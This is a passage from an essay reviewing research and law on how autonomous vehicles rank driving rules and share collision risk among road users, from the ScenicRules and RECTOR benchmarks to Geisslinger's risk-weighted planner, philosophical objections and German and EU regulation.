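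### Do people agree with the ranking?

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 19 driving rules. The rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so the team sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. Safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions, come first, followed by rules about staying on the road and on the correct side. Rules about progress and comfort come last.

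One test of whether people agree with the rulebook's ranking used a dataset of 92 driving scenarios in which people had said which of two trajectories they preferred. Without the progress and comfort groups, the ranking matched the overall human preference in 80.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with about 84 per cent for a typical annotator.

Chang and colleagues then kept safety at the top and fitted a separate ranking of the other groups to each scenario. Agreement rose only to about 86 per cent, even though they had chosen the rankings to match the same answers. Reordering these groups therefore can't explain the rest of the disagreement. Some of it is presumably noise, but how the rules score violations also matters. When the team checked whether only the AV's centre, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed.

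Chang and colleagues reasonably suggest that an ambulance on duty should put progress above some road rules. But a company that writes separate rankings for different scenarios needs another rule to determine which ranking applies.

One scenario supports ranking by fault. Several pedestrians come very close to the AV, and the default ranking favours a lane change to give them more room. Most annotators wanted the AV to hold its course, and the researchers' explanation was that the pedestrians had caused the problem. The annotators had no liability to avoid, so companies aren't the only ones who care who caused a danger.

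People seem to agree most about the highest priorities. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) compared a safety-first ranking with the choices of 21 people in seven scenarios. All 21 agreed with the ranking in two scenarios. Agreement was weakest where the choice depended on progress, the simplicity of the manoeuvre or less obvious signs of danger. This fits Censi and colleagues' view that every priority below human safety is open for discussion.

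Chang and colleagues also used their rules to find faults in two simulated drivers, one that follows a given path using hand-written controls and one trained by trial and error. They tested both drivers in 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports, searching 30 variations of each for failures. Depending on the driver and the type of scenario, between 77 and 99 per cent of runs broke at least one rule. A run counted even if it broke only a minor rule, so these percentages make the drivers look worse than they were.

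The team's error score is more informative because it gives more weight to higher-ranked rules. It runs from 0, when a driver breaks no rules, to 1, when it breaks them all. In common scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the hand-written driver averaged 0.127 and the trained one 0.134. In near-accidents, also without pedestrians or cyclists, the hand-written driver averaged 0.470 and the trained one 0.252, so the hand-written driver's good results in ordinary traffic were a poor guide to how it would behave in an emergency.

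### A test on recorded traffic

Hajieghrary and colleagues, most of whom work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, tested a ranking of rules on recorded traffic. In their research system, a neural network proposes six trajectories for the next five seconds. RECTOR scores these against rules in four tiers, in order of priority: safety, legal, road and comfort. It eliminates trajectories tier by tier. If every trajectory violates a safety rule, RECTOR returns the least bad one and sends a warning so that other software can brake or plan again.

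Choosing the trajectory in which the network had most confidence led to a safety or legal violation in 28.6 per cent of 43,219 cases drawn from Waymo's recordings. Using the ranking instead reduced this to 20.4 per cent. The recorded traffic couldn't react to the chosen trajectory, so these figures don't show how the AV would have performed on the road.

A weighted sum that gave every rule the same weight did equally well. The ranking could make a difference only in the 171 cases, or 0.4 per cent, that contained a conflict between tiers. The improvement therefore came from checking the rules at all, and the data barely tested the ranking. Both methods also protected against a badly mistaken network. When the researchers inserted an unsafe trajectory and gave it the highest confidence, the confidence-based method chose it every time, while the two rule-checking methods rejected it in about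 96 per cent of cases.

Putting safety first helps only if the software can detect danger. RECTOR's quick collision check misses 80.7 per cent of the cases that a fuller evaluation flags. Those missed cases score zero, so the ranking can't prioritise avoiding them. Hajieghrary and colleagues recommend running the fuller check on the chosen trajectory.

The team also trained a network to predict which rules apply in each scene. It did badly on rules for rare situations, which had few examples, and ten of the 28 rules never came up. Leaving every rule switched on worked slightly better and needed no training.

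One of the ten was a rule about speed in school zones. RECTOR puts it in the comfort tier, below lane keeping, and the software that chooses the trajectory cannot score it. This did not affect the results, because no case in the data involved a school zone, but it would matter outside a school at drop-off time.

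## How should risk be shared among the people on the road?

Putting people's safety above everything else doesn't determine how to divide danger between the child and the cyclist. Some engineers therefore estimate each person's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, and compare trajectories by how they distribute that risk. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built a planner on this idea in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*.

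Risk has to be shared even when nobody is about to crash. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes an AV driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left puts more risk on the AV's passengers, because the truck is so heavy, and moving right puts more on the cyclist. Any position in the lane divides the risk between them, whether or not an engineer thought about it. The formula for dividing this risk also covers emergencies, where a collision is more probable. A trolley case is the extreme in which every probability is 0 or 1.

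### Estimating the risk to each person

The planner generates candidate trajectories for the next two seconds by combining sideways positions with speeds. A neural network predicts each detected road user's future position as a bell-shaped distribution centered on the most likely point. The probability of a collision at a given moment is roughly the share of that distribution inside the AV's outline, with an allowance for the other road user's size.

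To estimate harm, the planner first works out how much a collision with B would change A's velocity:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the collision angle. If a 2,000 kg AV hits a 30 kg child at 4.3 m/s, her velocity changes by about 4.2 m/s and the AV's by about 0.06 m/s. The planner then converts Δv into a harm score between 0 and 1:

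H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constant c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. The team fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. H is the estimated probability that an injury is serious or worse, so the risk R = pH is roughly a person's chance of serious injury. The team left out age and gender, and declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Because each person's risk varies along a trajectory, the planner keeps the highest value.

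### Four terms and a cap

The planner next sorts the trajectories into those that are physically impossible, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. It scores the valid ones on risk, progress and comfort. If none are valid, it takes the best group available and considers only risk.

In Geisslinger's dissertation, the risk cost of a trajectory affecting n people is

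J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The weights w determine how much each term counts:

- J_B is the average of everyone's risk, so minimising it minimises total risk.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between two people, which measures inequality.
- J_M is (max H)^γ, based on the worst harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely. The exponent γ brings this term down to a size similar to the others.
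- J_R is Σ rᵢRᵢ, where rᵢ is person i's responsibility for the danger, from 0 up to but not including 1.

Subtracting the last term weights person i's risk by 1 − rᵢ in the average. Because rᵢ stays below 1, the AV never gains by endangering someone who is at fault.

Geisslinger combines the principles because each gives strange answers alone. A vehicle that only minimised total risk would expose one person to a 50 per cent chance of the greatest possible harm, and the other to no risk, rather than expose both to a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A vehicle that only equalised risk would choose certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10 per cent chance of slight harm to one.

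### The child, the cyclist and the passenger

Suppose the child has stepped out and the AV can either brake in its lane (option A) or brake and move towards the centre line (option B). Option B gives the child more room but endangers the cyclist and the AV's own passenger. The figures are invented.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Child's risk | 3% | 0.5% |
| Cyclist's risk | 0 | 2% |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 1% |
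| Total risk | 3% | 3.5% |
| Average risk | 1% | 1.17% |
| Average difference between two people | 2% | 1% |
| Highest individual risk | 3% | 2% |

Option A has the lower total risk, while option B shares risk more equally and lowers the highest risk any one person faces. If the weights on total risk (w_B), equality (w_E) and the person at highest risk (w_M) add up to 1, A's advantage is w_B / 6 and B's is w_E + w_M, or 1 − w_B. A therefore wins only if total risk gets more than six sevenths of the weight, or about 86 per cent.

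That calculation treats the person at highest risk as the worst off, but Geisslinger's formula uses the greatest harm. Suppose the child's 3 per cent risk in option A is a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 0.3, while the cyclist's 2 per cent risk in option B is a 2.5 per cent chance of a harm of 0.8, the greatest in either option. The worst-off term now favours A. Geisslinger's weights, taken from a survey, are 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for greatest harm. With these weights, who is put in danger depends on γ, a constant introduced to put the terms on a similar scale. The planner chooses A if γ is 31 and B if γ is 32.

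The equality term also faces what philosophers call the levelling-down objection. If total risk and equality have the same weight, those two terms together give option A the same score as an option in which all three people face a 3 per cent risk. The second option puts the cyclist and the passenger at greater risk without making the child any safer, but the gain in equality cancels out the added risk. The survey weights avoid the problem here because they give total risk much more weight than equality.

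A cap on individual risk can make the weights irrelevant. If no individual may face a risk above 2.5 per cent, the planner rejects A and chooses B. If the cap is 1.5 per cent, both options exceed it, so the weights matter again.

Geisslinger points out that sharing risk also differs from sharing money because the total risk depends on the choice. At the parked van, the total depends mostly on the speed the AV chose earlier, and so partly on the weight the planner gives to progress.

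### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection that includes recorded traffic and dangerous situations built by hand. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the AV's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. Their planner gave equal weight to total risk, equality and greatest harm. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, they found much lower risks to people outside the AV than under the selfish planner, and similar risks to the AV. The harm from simulated crashes differed less, partly, they thought, because there were few crashes.

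Geisslinger later repeated the test with the survey weights and then with each principle alone. The table shows the total harm score from all the crashes.

| Planner | AV | Everyone else | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
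| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner cut total harm by 46 per cent. Compared with the selfish planner, the survey-weighted planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56 per cent and increased harm to the AV by 6 per cent. That is a good trade, but minimising total risk alone did almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists and slightly better overall. The data therefore strongly support counting other people's risk but only weakly support the more elaborate formula.

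The cap had a clearer effect. In one scenario, an AV approached a slow scooter from behind on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. It overtook without a cap but stayed behind with a cap of one in ten million, although it had no rule about overtaking. Across all the scenarios, a cap of one in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a stricter cap of one in a million reduced it only to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this to the simulated traffic following fixed paths, which meant other vehicles wouldn't brake for an AV that had slowed down. For the same reason, neither study tested the responsibility term.

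### How much should the worst-off person count?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the objection is that some of the principles have been taken out of context and may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

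The principles conflict. In some of Geisslinger's scenarios, different principles lead to trajectories that are on average more than 10 m apart after two seconds. He treats such conflicts as the reason for having weights. That is a fair reply to the complaint that the planner can't reach a decision, but the weights don't explain why the decision should go one way rather than the other.

The complaint about context seems strongest for the greatest-harm term, which Geisslinger traces to John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls was concerned with the basic institutions of a society, and imagined people choosing them without knowing their own position or the odds of being in any particular one. The planner has already calculated the odds of each harm, but the greatest-harm term doesn't include them.

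Derek Leben's 2017 Rawlsian algorithm uses probabilities to give the worst-off person the best available chance of survival. Leben thinks people could all agree to this rule if they didn't know which of those affected they would be. Keeling objects that it gives too much weight to the worst-off person's claim.

Suppose twenty people are in danger. Under the first action, one has a 10 per cent chance of survival and the other nineteen are safe. Under the second, all twenty have an 11 per cent chance. Leben's rule selects the second action because the lowest chance of survival is higher, even though the expected number of deaths rises from 0.9 to 17.8. Somebody with an equal chance of being any of the twenty would have a 95.5 per cent chance of survival under the first action, so it's hard to see why they would agree to the second.

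A defender of giving the worst-off person absolute priority could say that Rawls's choosers aren't supposed to reason from odds. That is more plausible for designing a whole society than for a road where the AV has counted the people. A better response is to give the worst-off person extra weight but not absolute priority. This is a weighted sum again, and it leaves open how much extra weight is fair.

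### Should passengers bear more?

Under these principles, it does not matter why somebody is at risk. Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that people should bear more of the risk if they voluntarily do something that foreseeably creates danger when they have reasonable alternatives. Choosing to ride in an AV typically meets this description, so Kauppinen would have AVs shift the larger share of risk from innocent outsiders to their users by default.

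Discounting the passenger's risk can change the verdict in the example, even for someone who cares only about total risk. If her 1 per cent counts for half, option B's total falls from 3.5 to 3, equal to option A's. If it counts for less than half, B has the lower total. The argument for discounting is weaker if she can't drive and has no bus to take, because she then lacks a reasonable alternative. An AV can't easily get this information about her. Kauppinen regards such gaps in information as a moral reason to restrict the use of AVs, though other reasons could outweigh it.

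Geisslinger and colleagues' responsibility term follows a similar idea, assigning a small responsibility to all motorised road users because of the danger their vehicles bring. It also applies to people who break traffic rules. The planner calculates where each road user could physically and legally go, and if a collision would happen outside that area, it assigns responsibility to that road user. A child who runs into the road could therefore lose some of her protection. If her risk counted for half, option A's total would fall to 1.5 and B's only to 3.25, so the AV would have a stronger reason to leave the danger with her. Most people would excuse a young child, but the planner is designed to ignore age. The team acknowledges a related difficulty, that a careless pedestrian differs morally from one who is running for his life.

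In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue that an AV does not make ethical decisions, because it does not understand what its numbers mean. They still expect engineers to consider ethics. They imagine a coffee machine that serves young men but never old women. The machine has no opinion of either group, but its makers still have to stop it from discriminating. Similarly, Evans and her colleagues want the makers of AVs to build in limits on harm.

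On their account, each road user has a claim to safety, and a weight called a valence strengthens or weakens it. A profile then determines what the AV does when it can't satisfy every claim. One profile would protect the person with the highest valence unless this put the passenger at severe risk. Another would forbid the AV to endanger people who had no part in creating the situation, which would probably rule out option B because it endangers the cyclist. Valences may reflect age or gender, which Geisslinger and colleagues exclude and some legal rules forbid makers to use.

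Evans and colleagues disagree with Geisslinger more substantially about ordinary driving, where they say an AV can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. This is true if being safe means not being hit, but the AV between the truck and the cyclist can't reduce both risks to zero by changing its position. Their algorithm also applies the valences in normal driving, so the two approaches are closer in practice than their descriptions suggest.

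### Risk from another driver's point of view

In a February 2026 study, Tolksdorf and colleagues object that Geisslinger's planner estimates risk only from the AV's point of view. Suppose an AV overtakes a slower car through its blind spot and cuts in. The AV has tracked the car throughout, so it calculates a low risk, but the other driver didn't know it was there. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would harm each party. This seems mistaken, since the planner's harm formula gives a child and an AV very different values.

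One planner for autonomous vehicles (AVs) estimates two risks for every other road user. One uses the AV's uncertainty about that road user's movements, and the other uses that road user's presumed uncertainty about the AV's. The planner can minimise the first ("egoistic"), the second ("altruistic") or the average of the two ("collective"), while also trying to make progress. In one simulated merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they couldn't.

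Across 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions, collective planning increased the AV's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent compared with egoistic planning, and reduced that of each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Altruistic planning had the worst overall result because it put the AV at considerable risk without making other people consistently much safer.

These percentages describe changes in the quantities the planner was built to minimise, not in crashes or injuries. The other vehicles again followed fixed paths. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, as low, moderate or high, because models of how other people perceive an AV are still at an early stage.

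Another question is whose estimate of the probability of a collision should count, the AV's or the other driver's. If the AV knows it will miss the other car, the driver not knowing this doesn't by itself make a collision more likely. But a surprised driver may swerve, and being frightened by a near miss is bad even when nobody is hurt. Both are good reasons for an AV to consider what others can see, though its estimate of the risk will then partly reflect alarm as well as danger.

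### Who may set the weights?

Geisslinger and colleagues say that all road users should agree on the weights, but also that letting users choose is an important requirement. These aims can conflict. A passenger who selects "protect me first" also changes the risk to a cyclist who had no say in that choice. Leaving the choice to companies has a similar problem. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) doubts that firms will comply with ethical restrictions that reduce profits, because they are organised to satisfy their customers.

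Geisslinger surveyed the public online. Each of nine questions offered two options, and each option gave two people different probabilities and degrees of harm. Participants weren't told that they were either of these people, which was meant to make their answers impartial. After he excluded those who had clicked through too fast, 247 participants remained, mostly young, male and German. From their answers he calculated average weights of 53.5 per cent for total risk, 11.7 per cent for equality and 34.7 per cent for greatest harm.

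Some combination of weights reproduced all nine answers for 80.6 per cent of participants, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers, so the formula describes many people's choices quite well. But participants disagreed widely, and their weights on greatest harm ranged over about 85 percentage points. Geisslinger accepts that the average is a compromise nobody agreed to, and suggests asking people in future which settings they could accept. That seems a better question, provided the sample includes plenty of people who walk and cycle.

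A regulator would also need to check which weights a company was using. Geisslinger suggests requiring companies to disclose how their software handles ethical requirements, or testing AVs in scenarios where the principles lead to different trajectories. In most single scenarios he could hardly see a difference between the selfish planner and the one using survey weights, although their harm totals diverged across 2,000 scenarios. A short driving test would probably not reveal that a company had secretly favoured its passengers.

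### Can the estimates bear the weight?

Small errors in the risk estimates can change who bears the risk. If the cyclist's true risk in option B is 1.4 per cent and not 2, the total falls to 2.9 per cent, and B is better than A even on total risk. An error that multiplies every probability by the same factor wouldn't affect that comparison, but it would change how much risk the cap allows. A planner that underestimates every risk tenfold, with a limit of 1 in 100,000, actually allows a risk of 1 in 10,000.

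Geisslinger says that his planner underestimates collision probabilities. Its bell-shaped distributions for other vehicles' positions spread beyond the road, so they assign some probability to places where a vehicle couldn't be and too little to places where it could. The planner also accounts only for uncertainty about where other road users will go, not for the possibility that the AV has misjudged where they are now or failed to detect them.

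This last omission matters most at the parked van. The planner calculates risks only for road users it has detected, so the child doesn't appear in any of the four terms until she steps out. Until then, the danger to her can't make 13 m/s score worse than 10 m/s, whatever the weights. Engineers could add a probability for pedestrians the AV can't see, as in the model Roff prefers, but if they set it too low, the AV would still pass at 13 m/s.

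## What does the law require when harm cannot be avoided?

The law clearly excludes some ways of distributing risk but leaves many other choices to the manufacturer. Germany and the European Union have rules about whom an AV may endanger to protect others, and courts worked out principles for emergencies long before AVs existed.

### The German commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people, including philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, to write ethical rules for automated driving. This group, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), produced 20 rules.

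The commission mainly advises preventing dilemmas by designing vehicles that drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. If harm is unavoidable, an AV must allow damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission realised that this ranking could lead to bad outcomes, for instance if an AV hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill. It adopted the ranking anyway, because engineers could implement it and it would work in most cases.

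The commission thought that nobody could write a standard rule for choosing between human lives, because the right choice depends on the specific situation and on people's unpredictable behavior. It noted that under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court that considers the circumstances may excuse him by finding that he wasn't culpable. An engineer who makes the choice in advance can't count on that excuse.

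The commission still set some limits:

- An AV must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The commission argues that an AV can reduce the number of injuries without offsetting victims against one another, because nobody knows before a crash who the victims will be. If a program lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it eventually harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everybody but injures a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

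Once particular people are in danger, the commission says an AV may not sacrifice one to save several. It cites a 2006 judgment by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked planes. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments.

I don't think timing fully removes the conflict, because a program that reduces the number of victims has to do so in particular emergencies, sometimes by steering towards the smaller group. The commission nearly conceded this. It thought that if several people are already in imminent danger, it might be reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people, but its members couldn't agree and asked for more research. This unresolved case doesn't include the child and the cyclist, because the cyclist is in no danger until the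 AV swerves.

### What became law

In 2021 Germany put part of this into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act. As Hölzer summarises it, an AV needs an accident-avoidance system that

- avoids and reduces harm
- considers the importance of different legal interests when it can't protect them all, and gives human life the highest priority
- doesn't weigh people by personal characteristics when harm to human life is unavoidable

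These requirements don't include the commission's ban on offsetting victims or its protection for uninvolved people.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation similarly bans weighting by personal characteristics. It also forbids an AV to put its occupants' lives above those of people outside the vehicle, and says that the AV's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take vulnerability into account. An "occupants first" policy, like the one Mercedes retracted in 2016, would therefore be illegal for vehicles the regulation covers.

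The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation with effect from 24 March 2026 but left these points unchanged. It mainly concerns vehicles that park themselves, which may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anyone in their path. This effectively limits their speed where they can't see far, because even at 8 m/s the AV in the parked-van example needs 5.6 m to stop.

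The rule for ordinary streets is weaker. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the AV must reduce its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. An AV that passes the van at 13 m/s and hits the child at 4.3 m/s has slowed by 31 km/h, so it complies. If the child appears 8 m ahead, the same AV slows by only 14 km/h and doesn't comply, but one that passed at 10 m/s would slow by 29 km/h and comply. The rule doesn't specify how far away the pedestrian appears, so whether an AV passing at 13 m/s complies depends on the distance used in the test.

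UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars with a human ready to take over, is more specific about swerving. According to Hölzer, the regulation allows a swerve only if it is at least as safe as braking for everyone, does not cause a collision with another road user in the AV's predicted path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard.

Hölzer, who works for Mercedes-Benz, thinks the German law leads to much the same result, because swerving can't be justified as reducing harm unless the AV can foresee the outcome. It usually can't, so braking should be the default. This seems right for most city streets. But the effects of braking are also uncertain, and if the opposite lane is clearly empty, steering around the child meets all three UN conditions.

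### Numbers, odds and blame

In the earlier example of risk sharing, braking in the lane left all the risk with the child, while moving towards the centre line shifted some of it to the cyclist and the passenger. The EU regulation requires the AV to "minimise risks" to its occupants and other road users. A manufacturer could read this as minimising the total risk, which favours braking, or as minimising the highest risk to any individual, which favours moving towards the centre line.

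The regulation also doesn't specify whether saving five people justifies endangering one, how to compare a small chance of death with a near-certain broken leg, or whether someone who created the danger should bear more of it. Fault isn't clearly a personal characteristic, so a manufacturer could apparently give less weight to the risk to a jaywalker, or give it full weight.

The EU rule forbids an AV from prioritizing its occupants, but nothing in these points prevents it from giving them the lowest priority, as Kauppinen's argument about voluntary risk might support. The German commission gave occupants more protection by denying that merely using a car gives anyone a duty to sacrifice himself for others.

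### Can an AV consider vulnerability but ignore age?

The two EU requirements don't contradict each other, even though a child is vulnerable partly because of her age. The ban on weighting applies only when the AV can't avoid putting somebody's life at risk, while vulnerability can influence everything it does before that. An AV that slows down near a school because children may be about isn't ranking anyone's life above or below a child's. Even in a forced choice, the AV can take into account that a cyclist has no bodywork around her, because that is a fact about how she is travelling.

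A wheelchair is also a means of travel, but people usually use one because of their physical constitution, which the German commission listed as a forbidden ground. Frailty causes a similar difficulty. Suppose an AV must hit one of two pedestrians and estimates that the 80-year-old is three times as likely to die as the 30-year-old. It could value their lives equally and still steer towards the younger one, because this lowers the expected number of deaths. The manufacturer could say that age affected only the estimate of harm. But the younger pedestrian would still be hit because of her age, which the ban seems meant to prevent. Geisslinger and his colleagues avoided the problem by leaving age out of their harm estimates, which made the estimates somewhat less accurate.

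Some measures of harm unintentionally take personal characteristics into account. For instance, a car following the rule about energy transferred to human bodies would steer towards a child rather than a heavier adult, but a regulator would not discover this by searching the code for the word "age".

### A duty to each road user

Lawyers usually start by asking what road users owe each other, rather than which of them should be harmed. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) bases a planner's priorities on this approach, using American law. Every driver owes every other road user a duty of care, and in ordinary traffic an AV can fulfil all these duties while obeying the traffic code. A situation is exceptional if a duty conflicts with the code, or if duties to different people conflict.

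Their principles are, in short:

- The AV must not breach its duty to one person in order to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may break a traffic rule if this is necessary to avoid or reduce an imminent collision, obeying the rule would do more harm, and nobody else's safety suffers.
- Otherwise, it obeys explicit rules.
- Where a rule calls for judgement, it may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, provided the risk is reasonable.

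The legal defence of necessity allows drivers to break traffic rules in some emergencies. In Florida, for example, the defendant must have reasonably believed there was an emergency and must not have intentionally caused it. The threatened harm must have been significant and imminent, with no reasonable alternative for avoiding it, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done. In a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

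If a van has stopped in the AV's lane but nobody is in danger, necessity doesn't apply. If the local code lets drivers cross the line to pass an obstruction, the AV may do so when it is reasonably safe. If the code forbids crossing without exception, the AV must wait, and a developer who thinks the rule is pointless should raise it with the regulator.

When a child steps out from behind a parked van, the planner first looks for a lawful trajectory that avoids her and leaves everyone enough room. If there is none, it allows less room between the AV and the child, but not between the AV and anyone else. If that fails, it looks for a trajectory that breaks the traffic code but lets the AV return to lawful driving or stop safely afterwards. If it still can't avoid her, the AV brakes and steers as hard as it can without endangering others. The AV therefore crosses the solid line if the opposite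 lane is empty, and brakes in its own lane if the cyclist is close.

If the cyclist is 60 m away, the answer depends on how much room is enough. Suppose he rides at 5 m/s and the AV needs 2 s at 13 m/s to swing out and back. They approach each other at 18 m/s, so 24 m remain between them when the AV returns to its lane. If the engineers set the minimum distance at 20 m, the AV steers around the child. If they set it at 30 m, the AV stays in its lane and hits her.

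The 30 m result is hard to defend, because the AV would injure a child to avoid startling a cyclist. It is also stricter than the law requires. Florida's test compares the two harms, and a jury could easily find that the child's injury was worse. D'Amato and colleagues avoid most such comparisons because they don't want engineers to calculate one person's worth against another's. They warn that too large a safety distance can rule out useful evasive action, but choosing the distance involves some of the weighing they hoped to avoid.

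The duty of care also applies before the child appears. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for state traffic laws, requires a speed that is reasonable given "actual and potential hazards". A van that could hide a child is a potential hazard. Yet the proposed planner's safety distances account only for actions classed as reasonable. If the engineers decide that stepping out from behind a van isn't reasonable, driving at 13 m/s breaches no duty.

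If the AV was going too fast, its maker may lose the necessity defence for having created the emergency. D'Amato and colleagues still want the AV to cross the line to save the child, and they are right, because the company's earlier mistake is no reason to let her be hurt.

### Does necessity ever justify harming someone?

Crossing a painted line to save a life is an easy case for the necessity defence, but killing one person to save others is a much harder one. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy, and held that necessity was no defence to murder.

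In *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, Filippo Santoni de Sio examines which principles from Anglo-American necessity cases could guide AVs. He hopes that people who disagree about morality might still agree on an answer drawn from the law. In *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions*, Keeling replies that Santoni de Sio's answer doesn't secure this agreement.

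A utilitarian, for instance, has reason to reject any legal principle that forbids killing one person to save five. She might obey it because courts have authority, or because a society with settled rules does better, without agreeing that it gives the right answer.

People with different moral views can more easily agree to reject Pareto inefficient options, meaning those where another option is better for somebody and worse for nobody. If braking helps the child and harms no one, the AV should brake. But this test can't decide between braking in the lane and moving towards the centre line in the risk-sharing example, because moving over is better for the child and worse for the cyclist and the passenger.

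### Safe spaces

In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2021) gives a moral argument for a rule much like the strict duty of care. He thinks an AV shouldn't swerve if swerving puts anyone else at risk, even if it would save more people.

In one of Lawlor's cases, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One runs and safely reaches the far lane. Five follow too late and are in the path of a car that can't stop in time. The last stays on the pavement. The car can brake and hit the five, swerve right into the first runner, or swerve left into the person on the pavement. Most people immediately reject swerving onto the pavement, even if they would divert a trolley from five people to one. Lawlor's explanation is that the pavement is a "safe space", and the law shouldn't let a car drive into somebody there to save others. The first runner is protected too, because she is also somewhere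 she is allowed to be.

Lawlor could have appealed to the five people's recklessness, but he doubts that an AV could judge it, since wind might have blown them into the road. He thinks that if a motorcyclist carrying a passenger jumps a red light, the car should brake rather than swerve into a cyclist in the next lane. The passenger may be blameless, but avoiding that danger was the motorcyclist's responsibility.

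This gives the maker in the parked-van example the argument it lacked earlier. The cyclist is where he is entitled to be, so the AV may not drive at him to spare the child. The AV doesn't have to assess the child's age or whether she was careless.

Lawlor also treats the inside of the car as a safe space, so an AV shouldn't drive off a cliff to save pedestrians who run in front of it. But he assumes that the car is driving lawfully. If it came round a bend too fast, it is less clear why the pedestrians should be the ones harmed, although the passenger may have done nothing wrong either.

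Lawlor's rule is hardest to accept when the risks are very unequal. Suppose five passengers each have a 36 per cent chance of dying if their AV stays in the path of a truck. If it swerves, they are safe, but a pedestrian on the pavement has a 1 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 1.8 if the AV stays and 0.01 if it swerves. Lawlor would still forbid swerving, because he allows an AV to impose only "negligible" risks. He doesn't define these except to say that they are far below 1 per cent.

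Lawlor defends this with a medical comparison. A surgeon may not perform a procedure on a healthy man without his consent, even if it would save five patients and carried only a 1 per cent risk of killing him. But the surgeon needs the man's body to save the others, whereas the pedestrian contributes nothing to the rescue and the outcome would be better if he weren't there. Lawlor challenges his opponents to find a difference that matters, and this seems a good candidate.

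Lawlor's stronger reply to the objection that everyone would be safer if cars simply minimised deaths is that careful pedestrians could be at greater risk. Suppose half of all pedestrians are careful and half careless, and that under his rule cars kill 2 in every million careful pedestrians a year and 20 in every million careless ones. If minimising deaths changed these figures to 3 and 15, the average would fall from 11 to 9, but careful pedestrians would be worse off. That policy would fail the German commission's test, which requires the program to lower everyone's risk equally. Lawlor adds that people have more reason to be careful if their own caution protects them. Whether this would make roads safer overall is an empirical question, and his argument doesn't depend on the answer.

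### Is it enough to obey the law?

D'Amato and colleagues regard driving law as a social contract that already contains society's ethical decisions, so they argue that engineers can translate it into requirements with "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate". One advantage of this approach is that a company doesn't get to impose its own moral views on everybody else. Another is that legislators can change how a whole fleet behaves by changing a traffic rule.

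Much of the law consists of standards such as "reasonable" care, and engineers have to work out what these require in each situation. The Waymo vehicle that hit a child in Santa Monica was under the speed limit, but its speed might still have been unlawful. An engineer who tries to decide before the trip what speed would be lawful has to weigh the danger to children against the delay, which is still a judgement even if the result is called "legal compliance".

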